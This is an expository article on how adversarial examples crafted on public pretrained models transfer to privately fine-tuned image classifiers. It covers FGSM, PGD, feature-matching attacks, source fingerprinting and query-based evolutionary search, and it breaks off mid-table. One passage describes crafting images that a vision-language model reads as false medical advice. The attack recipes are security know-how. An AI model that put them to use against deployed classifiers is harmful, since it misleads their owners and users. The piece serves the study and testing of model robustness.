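# Adversarial transfer from a source model to its fine-tuned versions: how the attacks work and how transferability is measured

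## Adversarial examples, fine-tuning and attacks through a source model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, usually without a person noticing the change. In adversarial transfer, an attacker computes the alteration on one model, the source model, and then uses the altered input against another, the target model. Fine-tuned models are exposed to this attack because their source models are often public. A company that needs a classifier for X-rays or road signs usually downloads a public model, already trained on a very large dataset, and fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller dataset of its own. The company can keep the finished model secret, but an attacker can still download and study the public one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that growing reliance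 on pre-trained models makes organisations more vulnerable, though the warning also covers poisoned training data and hidden triggers.

### Finding the harmful change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r, measured by its length ‖r‖₂, such that the model f gives f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. A general-purpose optimiser slowly found approximate solutions for every image they tried. An average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel was enough to make the image classifier AlexNet label assorted photographs "ostrich".

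Most later work turns the problem round. It fixes the permitted size of the change and looks for the most damage within it:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss, which training reduces and which rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value, and its limit, ε, is the perturbation budget.

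The size of a budget depends on the scale of the inputs. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 lets each one change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020), one of the first studies of attacks on fine-tuned models, rescaled its images to run from −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so an ε of 0.1 on that scale equals 0.05 on the usual one. A change within the budget may still be visible. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on small greyscale pictures of clothing, which is about 25 and 51 steps per pixel.

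Such small changes can do so much harm because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.05 the sum grows by about 4.8. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, so with the same ε and m the sum grows 49 times as much. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

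From this argument they derived the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓℓ holds one number per input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value grows. The method keeps only the sign of each number and spends the whole budget in that direction. Take three pixels, with made-up gradients and a budget of eight steps:

| Pixel value (0–255) | Gradient | Sign | After the step | After clipping |
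|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.90 | + | 59 | 59 |
| 128 | −0.02 | − | 120 | 120 |
| 252 | 0.30 | + | 260 | 255 |

On the 0-to-1 scale, the first pixel goes from 0.200 to 0.231. The second moves just as far despite its tiny gradient, because each pixel has its own limit and the attacker gains nothing by staying below it. The third would leave the valid range, so the attack clips it to 255. If the gradients are per unit on the 0-to-1 scale, the loss rises by roughly 0.032. That is negligible, but such small increases add up across thousands of pixels.

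One such step is often enough to cause a misclassification. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a photograph that a classifier had labelled a robin with 98.23% confidence. After a perturbation with ε = 4/255, the classifier no longer labelled it a robin.

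A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓℓ(f(xₜ), y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the budget's edge. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, point out that the name is a little misleading, since an earlier iterated version of FGSM already projected in the same way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point inside the budget. Durgule's settings are typical of current practice: 20 steps, α = 0.25ε, a random start, clipping to the range 0 to 1 and, for the robustness score, the worst result of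 three restarts. With a budget of eight intensity levels, these settings would start the first pixel of the table anywhere between 43 and 59 and move it by two levels at each step.

PGD is used as a benchmark because of an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find much better solutions. This evidence concerns the model whose gradients the attack follows and doesn't show how well the resulting input works on a different model.

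### Encoder, head and three ways of fine-tuning

A neural classifier has two parts. The encoder g, often called the "backbone", turns an input into features, a list of numbers that describes it. The head h turns the features into a label, so f(x) = h(g(x)). The division matters because the new task usually has its own labels. For example, a company that sorts products into ten categories cannot directly use a public model with 1,000 output classes, so it replaces the old head with a new one.

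Adapting the model takes the least compute when the encoder is frozen and only the new head is trained. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues attacked a model adapted this way. They took a network with about a billion parameters, pretrained without labels on some ten million YouTube images, and trained a car detector on its last layer of features without changing the encoder. Hardly visible changes to photographs of cars made the detector miss the cars. They attacked the finished detector directly, but a frozen encoder also matters for transfer, because the source and target compute identical features. Any change an attacker produces in the public model's features appears exactly in the private model's, so whether the attack succeeds depends only on how the private model's head responds to that change.

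Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the new model starts with the old model's parameters and then trains on the new task's data. The two encoders are identical at first, and how much they later differ depends on the training.

A third family of methods adds small trainable parts and leaves the original weights alone. The best known is low-rank adaptation, from Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

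y = Wx + BAx

Here W stays frozen, and training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights, while A and B together hold 16,000 at an inner dimension, or rank, of 8. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, explains that B normally starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the public one, and that the owner can fold the product BA into W after training. The deployed model then has no visible add-on, and its matrices differ from the public ones by a low-rank correction, which can still have a large effect.

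### Direct, query and transferred attacks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights, and can run PGD on it directly. Outsiders seldom have this access to a private model, but its owner does. NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason for studying white-box attacks.

An attacker without the weights may still be able to send inputs to the target model and read its answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores shift as the input changes. If they contain only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between two labels, keeping changes that leave the input misclassified. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But the model's owner handles each query and may notice them or limit their number.

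An attacker can prepare a transferred attack without querying the target. The attacker computes the change on the source model and sends the target only the finished input. Much of the literature calls both query attacks and transferred attacks "black-box", which hides this difference, though Kurakin and colleagues separate black-box attacks with probing from those without. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by using queries to train an imitation of the target, known as a substitute, and then attacking the substitute.

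An attacker may be able to skip that work when the target is a fine-tuned model, because the public model it was built from is already similar to it. Two papers from 2026, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, assume an attacker who downloads a public encoder and uses it to craft inputs meant to mislead any model built on it, even after fine-tuning. Studies make different assumptions about what else the attacker knows, such as which public model the owner chose.

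### Transfer between unrelated models

Researchers knew that adversarial examples transfer between networks before they studied fine-tuning. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples that always fooled a network trained on the first half raised the error rate of a network with the same design, trained on the second half, to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they increased the average change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength still gave under 3%. The two networks therefore shared weaknesses even though they had no training images in common, but how much they seemed to share depended heavily on the size of the changes.

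Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) proposed that adversarial examples transfer because models that learn the same task tend to end up with similar gradients, and a change needs only to point broadly in the direction of the second model's gradient, with a large enough ε. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell two digits apart. On the ordinary images, adversarial examples transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. On data constructed to make the models learn different features, each model could still be fooled, but by a different change. Across the field, Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that transfer between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset.

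Transfer learning and transferability are easy to confuse. Transfer learning means applying what a model has learned on one task to another, and fine-tuning is its most common form. Transferability, in the security sense, is a property of adversarial examples. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the case where an example that fools one model also fools another. Attacks do not necessarily transfer to a model produced by transfer learning.

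"Target" is even more confusing, because in transfer learning the target domain is the new task and its data, while in security the target is the model under attack. Zhang and colleagues avoided the clash by renaming the two domains A and B. "Source" has the same problem. In one of their set-ups, two models start from a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the attacker uses one model to compute an attack on the other. The source model of the attack is then another model derived from the pre-trained network, rather than that network itself. "Targeted" has a separate meaning and describes an attack that aims at a particular wrong label.

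### The question of inheritance

Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial examples from a source model transferred better to a model fine-tuned from it than to one trained independently, even though fine-tuning made models more resistant to direct FGSM attacks.

More recent evidence points the same way. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, varying the architecture, the pre-training and the training images. They then attacked each detector at ε = 8/255, using each of the others as the source model. Under one of their two attacks, the success rate was 21.25 percentage points higher when the source and target shared a type of pre-training, either on ImageNet or on face recognition. This rate counts only the fakes that the target had detected before the attack. But the comparison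 includes detectors of different architectures, which cannot have inherited the same weights, so some of the effect may come from having learned similar things from similar data.

Adversarial examples transfer even between networks with no common ancestry, so a successful attack from the public model does not by itself prove that a fine-tuned model was derived from it. Such an attack also leaves open whether the fine-tuned model inherits weaknesses from its source beyond those that two models trained separately for the same task would share.

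## Stating what the attacker knows about the source

A measured rate of transfer to a fine-tuned model applies only to a particular kind of attacker, so a test starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. When the target is a fine-tuned model, what the attacker knows about the source matters most. Published attacks assume roughly four levels of this knowledge.

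| Level | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen source | The exact pre-trained weights, and the knowledge that the target kept its lower layers unchanged | The new head and any retrained upper layers |
| Retrained source | The exact pre-trained weights | The target's current weights, all of which have moved |
| Known pre-training data | The dataset behind the source, and other public models trained on it | The source's weights and perhaps its architecture |
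| Unknown source | Public models of the attacker's own choosing | Any information about the target's origin |

Older ways of classifying attackers don't capture these differences well. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) classifies attackers by their knowledge of the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. Under this scheme, an attacker who has the weights the target was fine-tuned from still counts as not knowing the target's parameters. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), a study of 352 fine-tuned models, calls attackers with such partial knowledge "grey-box".

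The threat model must also cover queries and data. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks in *SoK* by whether the attacker may query the target before sending the final input, how much the target's answers reveal, and how much relevant data the attacker starts with. They found that some researchers had compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers who knew less. When Suya, Suri and colleagues gave one older attack the same kind of knowledge as the new one, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

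An attacker who knows more can always use a method that requires less knowledge. Suya and colleagues built an attack that used the target's confidence score for its top label, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. To measure exposure at one level of attacker knowledge, a tester should therefore also run the attacks designed for less informed attackers and report the strongest result.

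In the threat model of *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, the defender has no control over the pre-training but complete control over the fine-tuning. The target's owner can therefore choose whether to freeze or retrain the source's layers, but cannot withdraw the public weights. The attacker's aim should also be stated, because an untargeted attack succeeds with any error, while *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* counts any label but the chosen one as a failure.

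### Known weights and frozen layers

In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who can download the source model (the "teacher") but cannot see the weights or training data of the target (the "student"). The attacker knows which layers the student's owner froze and prepares the adversarial image without querying the student.

The attack makes one image look like another to the frozen layers. Let T_K(x) be the features that the source computes from image x at layer K. The attacker picks an image x to alter and a guide image x_g from the class the target should wrongly report, then solves

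minimise ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_g)‖₂ subject to d(x′, x) < P

If the owner froze layer K and everything below it, and x′ matched the guide image perfectly at layer K, the target would give both images the same label, whatever the weights above layer K. In practice, the budget P prevents a perfect match. For an untargeted attack, Wang and colleagues tried five guide images from different classes and kept the closest match.

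The distance d is DSSIM, a measure of structural dissimilarity that compares brightness, contrast and local pixel patterns and is 0 for identical images. The budget is therefore a limit on DSSIM rather than an ε. Wang and colleagues chose budgets at which they themselves could not see the changes.

They attacked four targets, each fine-tuned in the way that gave the best ordinary accuracy. The rates below are shares of 1,000 attempts on images the target had classified correctly.

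| Target's task | Source | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 flowers | ResNet50 | none | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The success rates fall as the owner retrains more layers, but the rows also differ in task, number of classes and budget, and the flower model has a different architecture. The budget was 0.003 for faces and flowers and 0.005 for irises. For traffic signs, Wang and colleagues report the same success rates with a budget of 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another. The untargeted result for irises is weak evidence of transfer because random changes also disrupt that model. Deleting 2% of the pixels at random cut its accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%. The targeted result is much stronger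 evidence, since noise would rarely produce one chosen label out of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary white-box attack, which pushed images across the source's label boundaries. Fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled any of the four targets, so a tester who tried only this attack would have judged all four models safe. The researchers attribute the low rate to the target's new head, whose label boundaries differ from the source's.

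### Why retraining more layers weakens the attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack at each layer of the source. Against the face model, targeted success stayed above 88.4% when they matched features at layer 13 or higher, but fell to 1.2% at layer 10 and below. Shallow layers respond to lines and edges, and an attacker cannot make one face's edges resemble another's without visibly altering the picture. Deeper features are easier to imitate within the same perturbation budget.

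The traffic-sign model had ten frozen layers, and attack success peaked at the tenth. Success was lower at earlier layers because their features are, again, harder to imitate. It also fell at later layers because the owner had retrained them, so the target no longer computed the features that the attacker matched on the source. Retraining from the top down therefore leaves the attacker only the earlier layers, whose features are hardest to imitate. With the fully retrained flower model, success was low at every layer.

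Retraining every layer does not guarantee the protection seen in the flower model. In another test, Wang and colleagues followed a tutorial for PyTorch, a software library, to build a classifier of ants and bees from the public model ResNet18. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when they froze the source's layers and 87.4% when they retrained all of them. They suggest that the weights barely changed during 25 passes through the data at a low learning rate. The task is also easy for the attacker, because with only two classes, every error produces the label the attacker wants.

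Some owners also lack the data to retrain several layers. When Wang and colleagues cut the face model's training set from 90 images per person to 50 and froze only the first 13 layers, its accuracy fell to 19.1%. With all but the last layer frozen, it was 97.69%.

### Identifying the source from the target's answers

Keeping the source's name secret would move an attacker down the table, if the secret held. Wang and colleagues found a way to recover the name when the owner has trained only the last layer. Before the final conversion to probabilities, such a target computes

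S(x) = W_N·T_{N−1}(x) + B_N

where W_N and B_N are the weights and biases of the new layer. For each candidate source, the attacker crafts an image whose features T_{N−1}(x) are all close to zero. If the candidate is the true source, the first term vanishes and the target returns only its biases, which turn out to be nearly equal across classes. With any other source the features are not zero, and the scores vary as usual.

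Wang and colleagues measured the variation with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all values are equal. They built seven targets from seven different sources and sent each one ten images per candidate. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the true source and at least 0.443 for the others. The method also distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3. It failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose owners had retrained more than the last layer. An attacker can treat that failure as a sign to look for an easier target.

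Wang and colleagues then combined the two steps on a flower classifier built from a Google Cloud tutorial. The fingerprint images indicated that its source was the 2015 release of InceptionV3, and the attack computed on that release succeeded 96.5% of the time. They trained the classifier on their own machines and did not attack any customer's system.

This method needs the target's scores, but the one in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) needs only the top label. For each candidate source, it pairs ordinary photographs with synthetic images that have nearly the same features under that candidate. If the target gives both images the same label in most pairs, it probably uses that candidate's encoder. With seven candidates, the method identified the right source for all 126 targets with frozen encoders. Fifty pairs per candidate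 were enough, or 700 queries per target.

The method was less reliable when the true source was missing from the list. It returned no answer for 13 of 18 such targets and for 31 of 36 models trained from scratch, but wrongly named a source for the other ten. Accuracy also generally fell as Chen and colleagues fine-tuned more of the encoder.

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with still less access, who can query the candidate encoders but cannot download their weights. Synthesising the test images takes about a million queries per candidate, at an estimated cost of $100. None of these queries go to the target, which by the paper's settings receives only 310 images for six candidates. The method identified the encoder in 16 of 18 image-classification services that the team had built, and gave no answer for the other two. In one of the successes,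 a single matching image out of 50 decided the result. When the team removed the true encoder from the list of candidates, the method named a wrong one in one of six trials.

They also identified which of seven candidate image encoders was inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Using that encoder's public weights, they made images that look like harmless mosaics but that LLaVA read as false medical advice. They gave two examples, which show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

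Researchers trace language models for a different reason, usually to protect the original developer's ownership. *RAFP* (2025) defines the task as deciding, from queries alone, whether a suspect model derives from a given base model. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), methods that use only queries are still less reliable than those that inspect the weights.

Keeping the source secret therefore gives image models with a frozen public encoder little protection, and a cautious tester will assume that the attacker knows the source. Heavy retraining makes the source harder to identify, but an attacker may still learn its name from documentation or guess it from the few models in common use.

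### Only the pre-training data known

*Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) allows the owner to retrain every layer and drops the requirement in the 2020 study *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that the attacker know the architecture. The attacker knows that the target is a fine-tuned model and has the source's training data, ImageNet. In one version of the test, the attacker happens to pick the same VGG16 model that the owner fine-tuned, which amounts to the "retrained source" level. In the other, the attacker has only a ResNet-50, a different design trained on the same data.

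Transferred Evolutionary Strategies, or TES, works in two stages. The attacker first trains a generator, a network that turns an ordinary image into an adversarial one:

x̂ = x + ε·tanh(D(E(x)))

The attacker trains a generator on ImageNet pictures to fool the public model. The generator's encoder E compresses an image into a short code z, and its decoder D turns the code into a perturbation. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than the budget, here 8/255.

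The second stage adapts the result to the target, and for this the attacker needs a gradient from the public model. But the two models have different labels. The targets sort images from a dataset called Office-Home into 65 classes, some of which ImageNet lacks. TES gets round this with soft labels, which describe each of the target's classes by the public model's average prediction for it:

s_k = (1/n_k)·Σ f_A(x_j), summed over the n_k images x_j of class k

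Here f_A is the public model. For pictures of alarm clocks in the "Art" part of the dataset, the soft label gives 0.54 to "analog clock", 0.14 to "stop watch" and 0.08 to "wall clock". The fit is poor for clip-art pictures of beds, where the largest value is 0.10, for "envelope". To use the formula, the attacker also needs labelled images from the target's own task, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues do not list.

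A soft label replaces the missing true one, so the attacker can compute how the public model's prediction changes with the code z. TES then tries small random changes to the code, favouring the line of the public model's gradient, along which that prediction changes fastest. For each change, it sends the target two images, one with the change added and one with it subtracted, and compares the scores to decide which way to move. With 20 random changes per step, each step takes 40 queries. The search ends when the target makes an error or after 2,100 queries.

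The next table gives untargeted results against four VGG16 targets. The fool rate is a share of all test images, but the attack uses only images that the target classifies correctly, so the fool rate cannot exceed the target's ordinary accuracy.

| Target's images | Ceiling | Fool rate from the target's own source (mean queries) | Fool rate from a ResNet-50 (mean queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 72.02% | 71.60% (68) | 69.34% (301) |
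| Clipart | 76.17% | 48.80% (1,018) | 45.36% (1,157) |
| Product | 90.65% | 89.30% (51) | 87.05% (227) |
| Real World | 83.03% | 81.77% (73) | 79.01% (286) |

TES queries the target throughout the search, so these numbers are not comparable to the success rates of attacks that transfer without queries, such as Wang and colleagues' attack. Here, knowing less about the source mainly increases the number of queries needed. On Art, Product and Real World, the attacker with the wrong architecture fools the target on nearly as many images but needs about four times as many queries.

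The generator contributed more than the soft labels in the untargeted case. Without it, a search over the pixels of the Art images reached 51.85% after an average of 989 queries. TREMBA, an earlier method that searches a generator's codes but takes no gradient from the public model, reached 70.78% with 78 queries. Soft labels helped more when the attacker wanted the specific answer "TV" and had only the ResNet-50. In that case, TES reached 36.40% on Art and TREMBA reached 25.31%.

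### Nothing known about the source

An attacker who knows nothing about the target's origin can still try a popular public model as the source. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) assumed that the attacker didn't know the target's training data or weights and couldn't query it. They trained a generator on ImageNet pictures to alter images so that their middle-layer features differed as much as possible from those of the originals. Features at that depth tend to be general, so disrupting them may also disrupt a model for another task.

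With VGG-16 and a perturbation budget of 10/255, the attack's strongest variant cut the accuracy of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday images, from 93.78% to 52.81%. The accuracy of a house-number classifier fell only from 96.03% to 88.03%. The outcome depends heavily on the target's task, so the result for one target doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

### One target at several levels

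The TES experiments include attacks that send no queries, so different attackers can be compared on the same target. The figures below are for the VGG16 model fine-tuned on Art images, recalculated as shares of the images that the model classified correctly. The PGD attack uses soft labels, and the generator is the first stage of TES used alone.

| Public model the attacker uses | Attack | Mean queries to the target | Images that fool the target |
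|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 0 | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Generator | 0 | 29% |
| The target's own source | PGD | 0 | 70% |
| The target's own source | Generator | 0 | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | TES | 301 | 96% |
| The target's own source | TES | 68 | 99% |

A tester who ran PGD from the ResNet-50 would report that the model withstands seven in eight attacks. The same attack from the model's true source succeeds 70% of the time, and a few hundred queries almost entirely make up for not knowing the source. The relative difference between the two sources is larger when the attacker wants the model to answer "TV". Without queries, attacks from the ResNet-50 produce that answer for less than 1% of the images, and attacks from the true source produce it for 55%.

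The choice of public model affects the attack's success even when the attacker knows only the pre-training data. On the same images, a generator trained on VGG16 made a ResNet-50 target misclassify 15% of the images it had classified correctly, and one trained on DenseNet161 made it misclassify 28%. A tester with only this knowledge should try several public models before calling a target safe.

Knowing the source does not guarantee success either. On Clipart, the generator trained on the target's own source fooled the target on only 21% of the images it had classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TES gained little from its soft labels there because clip art looks least like ImageNet.

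The gap between the two public models in the table also doesn't show how much of the attacker's advantage comes from inherited weights, because the ResNet-50 differs from the target's source in both weights and architecture. A second VGG16, trained on ImageNet from a different random start, would separate the effect of the weights from that of the architecture.

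## Crafting test inputs when source and target share labels

Test inputs are easiest to craft when the source model sorts images into the same classes as the target. The correct label is then one of the source's outputs, so a tester can compute the loss on the source directly, without guide images or soft labels. Zhang and colleagues studied this case in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020). They gave the source and target the same architecture and varied where the target's weights came from, to compare a fine-tuned target with one that took no weights from the source.

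The attacker can craft the input without querying the target. Suppose the source classifies handwritten digits from MNIST and the target classifies those from USPS. The attacker takes a USPS test image, say a 7, perturbs it with one FGSM step computed on the source with 7 as the correct label, and gives the result to the target. The attack succeeds if the target no longer classifies the image as a 7. Because the image comes from the target's task, the source may never have trained on anything like it. Zhang and colleagues attacked only images that the target had classified correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as successes.

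### Three ways of training the pair

Zhang and colleagues trained the source and target in three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ("Scratch") | Trains on its own data | Starts from random weights and trains on the target's data |
| Fine-tuned ("FT") | Trains on its own data | Starts from the source's trained weights and continues on the target's data |
| Common initialisation ("CommonInit") | Starts from a third model's weights and continues on its own data | Starts from the same third model and continues on the target's data |

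The third arrangement is for attackers who have the public model that the target was fine-tuned from but cannot use its labels. For example, STL10 is a dataset of animals and vehicles with ten classes and only 5,000 training images. The owner of an STL10 classifier would naturally start from a model trained on ImageNet32, a lower-resolution version of ImageNet with more than a million images. But that model's 1,000 classes do not match STL10's ten, so the attacker cannot use it to compute the loss on an STL10 label.

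The attacker can avoid translating labels by downloading the ImageNet32 model, fine-tuning a copy on CIFAR10, whose classes are almost the same as STL10's, and running FGSM on that copy. Because the copy and the target were both fine-tuned from the ImageNet32 model, the attack can exploit any weaknesses they both kept from it.

CIFAR10 and STL10 have nine classes in common, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those. The remaining class is frogs in IBM's list of CIFAR10 classes and monkeys in STL10. According to TensorFlow's description of STL10, all of its images came from labelled ImageNet examples. The ImageNet32 model may therefore have trained on some of the pictures later used to test the target, which makes this pair a less clean test than the digits.

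Zhang and colleagues pointed out in their 2022 paper on Transferred Evolutionary Strategies that the attacker also has to pay for labels on the extra dataset.

### Five tasks with small images

Four of the five tasks use the digits 0 to 9. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, while SVHN and SynDigits show digits on coloured backgrounds. The table gives the number of training images for each model.

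| Source's data | Target's data | Third model's data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | USPS, 74 | SVHN, 604,000 |
| USPS, 7,400 | MNIST, 600 | SVHN, 604,000 |
| SVHN, 604,000 | MNIST, 600 | none |
| SVHN, 604,000 | SynDigits, 4,800 | MNIST, 60,000 |
| CIFAR10, 45,000 | STL10, 4,500 | ImageNet32, 1.28 million |

Zhang and colleagues drew the small target sets at random from larger ones to imitate an owner who has few labels. The 74 USPS images are 1% of that dataset's training images. The SVHN-to-MNIST task has no third model, and the main results for transferred attacks cover the other four tasks.

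Both models were small five-layer convolutional networks for the digits and 28-layer wide residual networks for CIFAR10 and STL10. All images were 32 by 32 pixels.

The digit tasks favour the attacker in a way that most real cases don't, because the targets apparently inherited the source's classification head as well as its encoder. The digit tasks all share the same ten labels, and Zhang and colleagues mention leaving out the final classification layer only when the third model came from ImageNet32. A target that inherits the head starts with the source's label boundaries. By contrast, Wang and colleagues blamed new heads for the failure of their ordinary white-box attack.

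### Results for handwritten digits

The clearest result comes from the USPS target with 74 training images, attacked with images crafted on the MNIST source at ε = 0.125. Adversarial accuracy stayed above 80% for the independently trained target, but was 70.59% for the target with common initialisation and 17.53% for the one fine-tuned from the MNIST source. An attacker could therefore make the fine-tuned model misclassify more than four in five of the images it normally classified correctly, without ever querying it.

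The gap widened as the perturbation budget ε grew, because the independent target's accuracy stayed fairly stable while that of the other two models fell steeply. A test at a single small ε could therefore miss most of the gap.

An exact copy of the parent was far more useful to the attacker than a sibling. One plausible reason is that in the fine-tuned pair, only the target's weights have changed since the two models were identical, and the target was fine-tuned on just 74 images. In the common-initialisation pair, both models' weights have changed, and the source was trained on 60,000 MNIST images.

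The fine-tuned target shares training as well as weights with its source, since it has in effect learned from MNIST as well as from its 74 USPS images. The independent target has seen only those 74 images. The difference of more than 60 percentage points therefore reflects the combined effect of inherited weights and inherited training.

At large budgets, the fine-tuned and common-initialisation targets were also much less accurate than the independent one on the other three tasks. The only exception is that common initialisation did not make the SynDigits target more exposed to the SVHN source once Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how well each target resists a direct attack. They suggest this is because the third model was trained on handwritten MNIST digits, which looked too different from both coloured datasets.

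On the −1 to 1 scale of these images, a budget of ε = 0.125 is about 16 intensity steps per pixel, twice the 8/255 common in later studies. The code repository, HKUST-KnowComp's *White-box and Black-box Attacks for Transfer Learning*, lists budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32, the largest of which is about 0.125 when divided by 255. It is unclear from the instructions whether the program adjusts these numbers for the −1 to 1 scale. If it does, the largest budget is 32 steps per pixel instead of 16.

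### Similar sources and a larger network

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the choice of source affects the target's vulnerability to transferred attacks. They trained source models on 5,000 images from either USPS or SVHN, then fine-tuned them on 600 MNIST images. USPS looks much more like MNIST than SVHN does. The target fine-tuned from USPS had higher ordinary accuracy and resisted direct attacks better, but it was more vulnerable to attacks computed on its source.

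The owner therefore faces a trade-off, because the source that helps most with the task also helps the attacker most. The comparison also suggests that the result for MNIST and USPS is worse for the owner than most would be, because the two datasets are so similar. However, it covers only one target task and two sources.

The SVHN-to-MNIST task was repeated with the 28-layer network to check that the result was not due to the small network. The fine-tuned target was again easier to attack from its source than the independent target was. Source and target still had the same architecture within each pair, so the experiment does not show how well the attack works when the attacker guesses the architecture wrongly.

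They also varied the number of target images from 50 to 500 and the number of source images from 1,000 to 500,000, but reported the effect only for direct attacks. It is unclear whether a USPS model fine-tuned on all 7,400 available images would still be as vulnerable to attacks crafted on its source model.

### One step or many

Early evidence suggested that FGSM examples transfer better than those from attacks with many steps. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports attacks on four ImageNet classifiers, each trained from its own random start. Two of them shared the Inception v3 design. With a budget of 16 intensity levels, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled the first of these two also fooled the second, compared with 46% for a basic iterative attack and 13% for an iterative attack that aimed at the least likely label. The paper suggests that using many steps fits the change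 too closely to the source's particular parameters.

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) found another reason the iterative attack had trailed FGSM. Researchers often set the step size by dividing the budget by the number of steps, so a pixel changed by the full budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. With a budget of 16 and four steps of 4, a pixel that moves up, up, down and up ends only 8 levels from where it began, while FGSM moves it by 16. With enough additional steps, the iterative attack overtook FGSM.

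Both studies used models that did not inherit weights from each other. For fine-tuned models, the best comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2022 experiments on Office-Home. They ran both attacks against the same VGG16 targets at ε = 8/255. PGD took 40 steps of 2/255, which add up to ten times ε. The source and target had different labels, and both attacks relied on soft labels. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that each attack caused the target to misclassify, recalculated from the published fool rates.

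| Target's images | FGSM from the target's own source | PGD from the target's own source | FGSM from a ResNet-50 | PGD from a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 36% | 70% | 13% | 13% |
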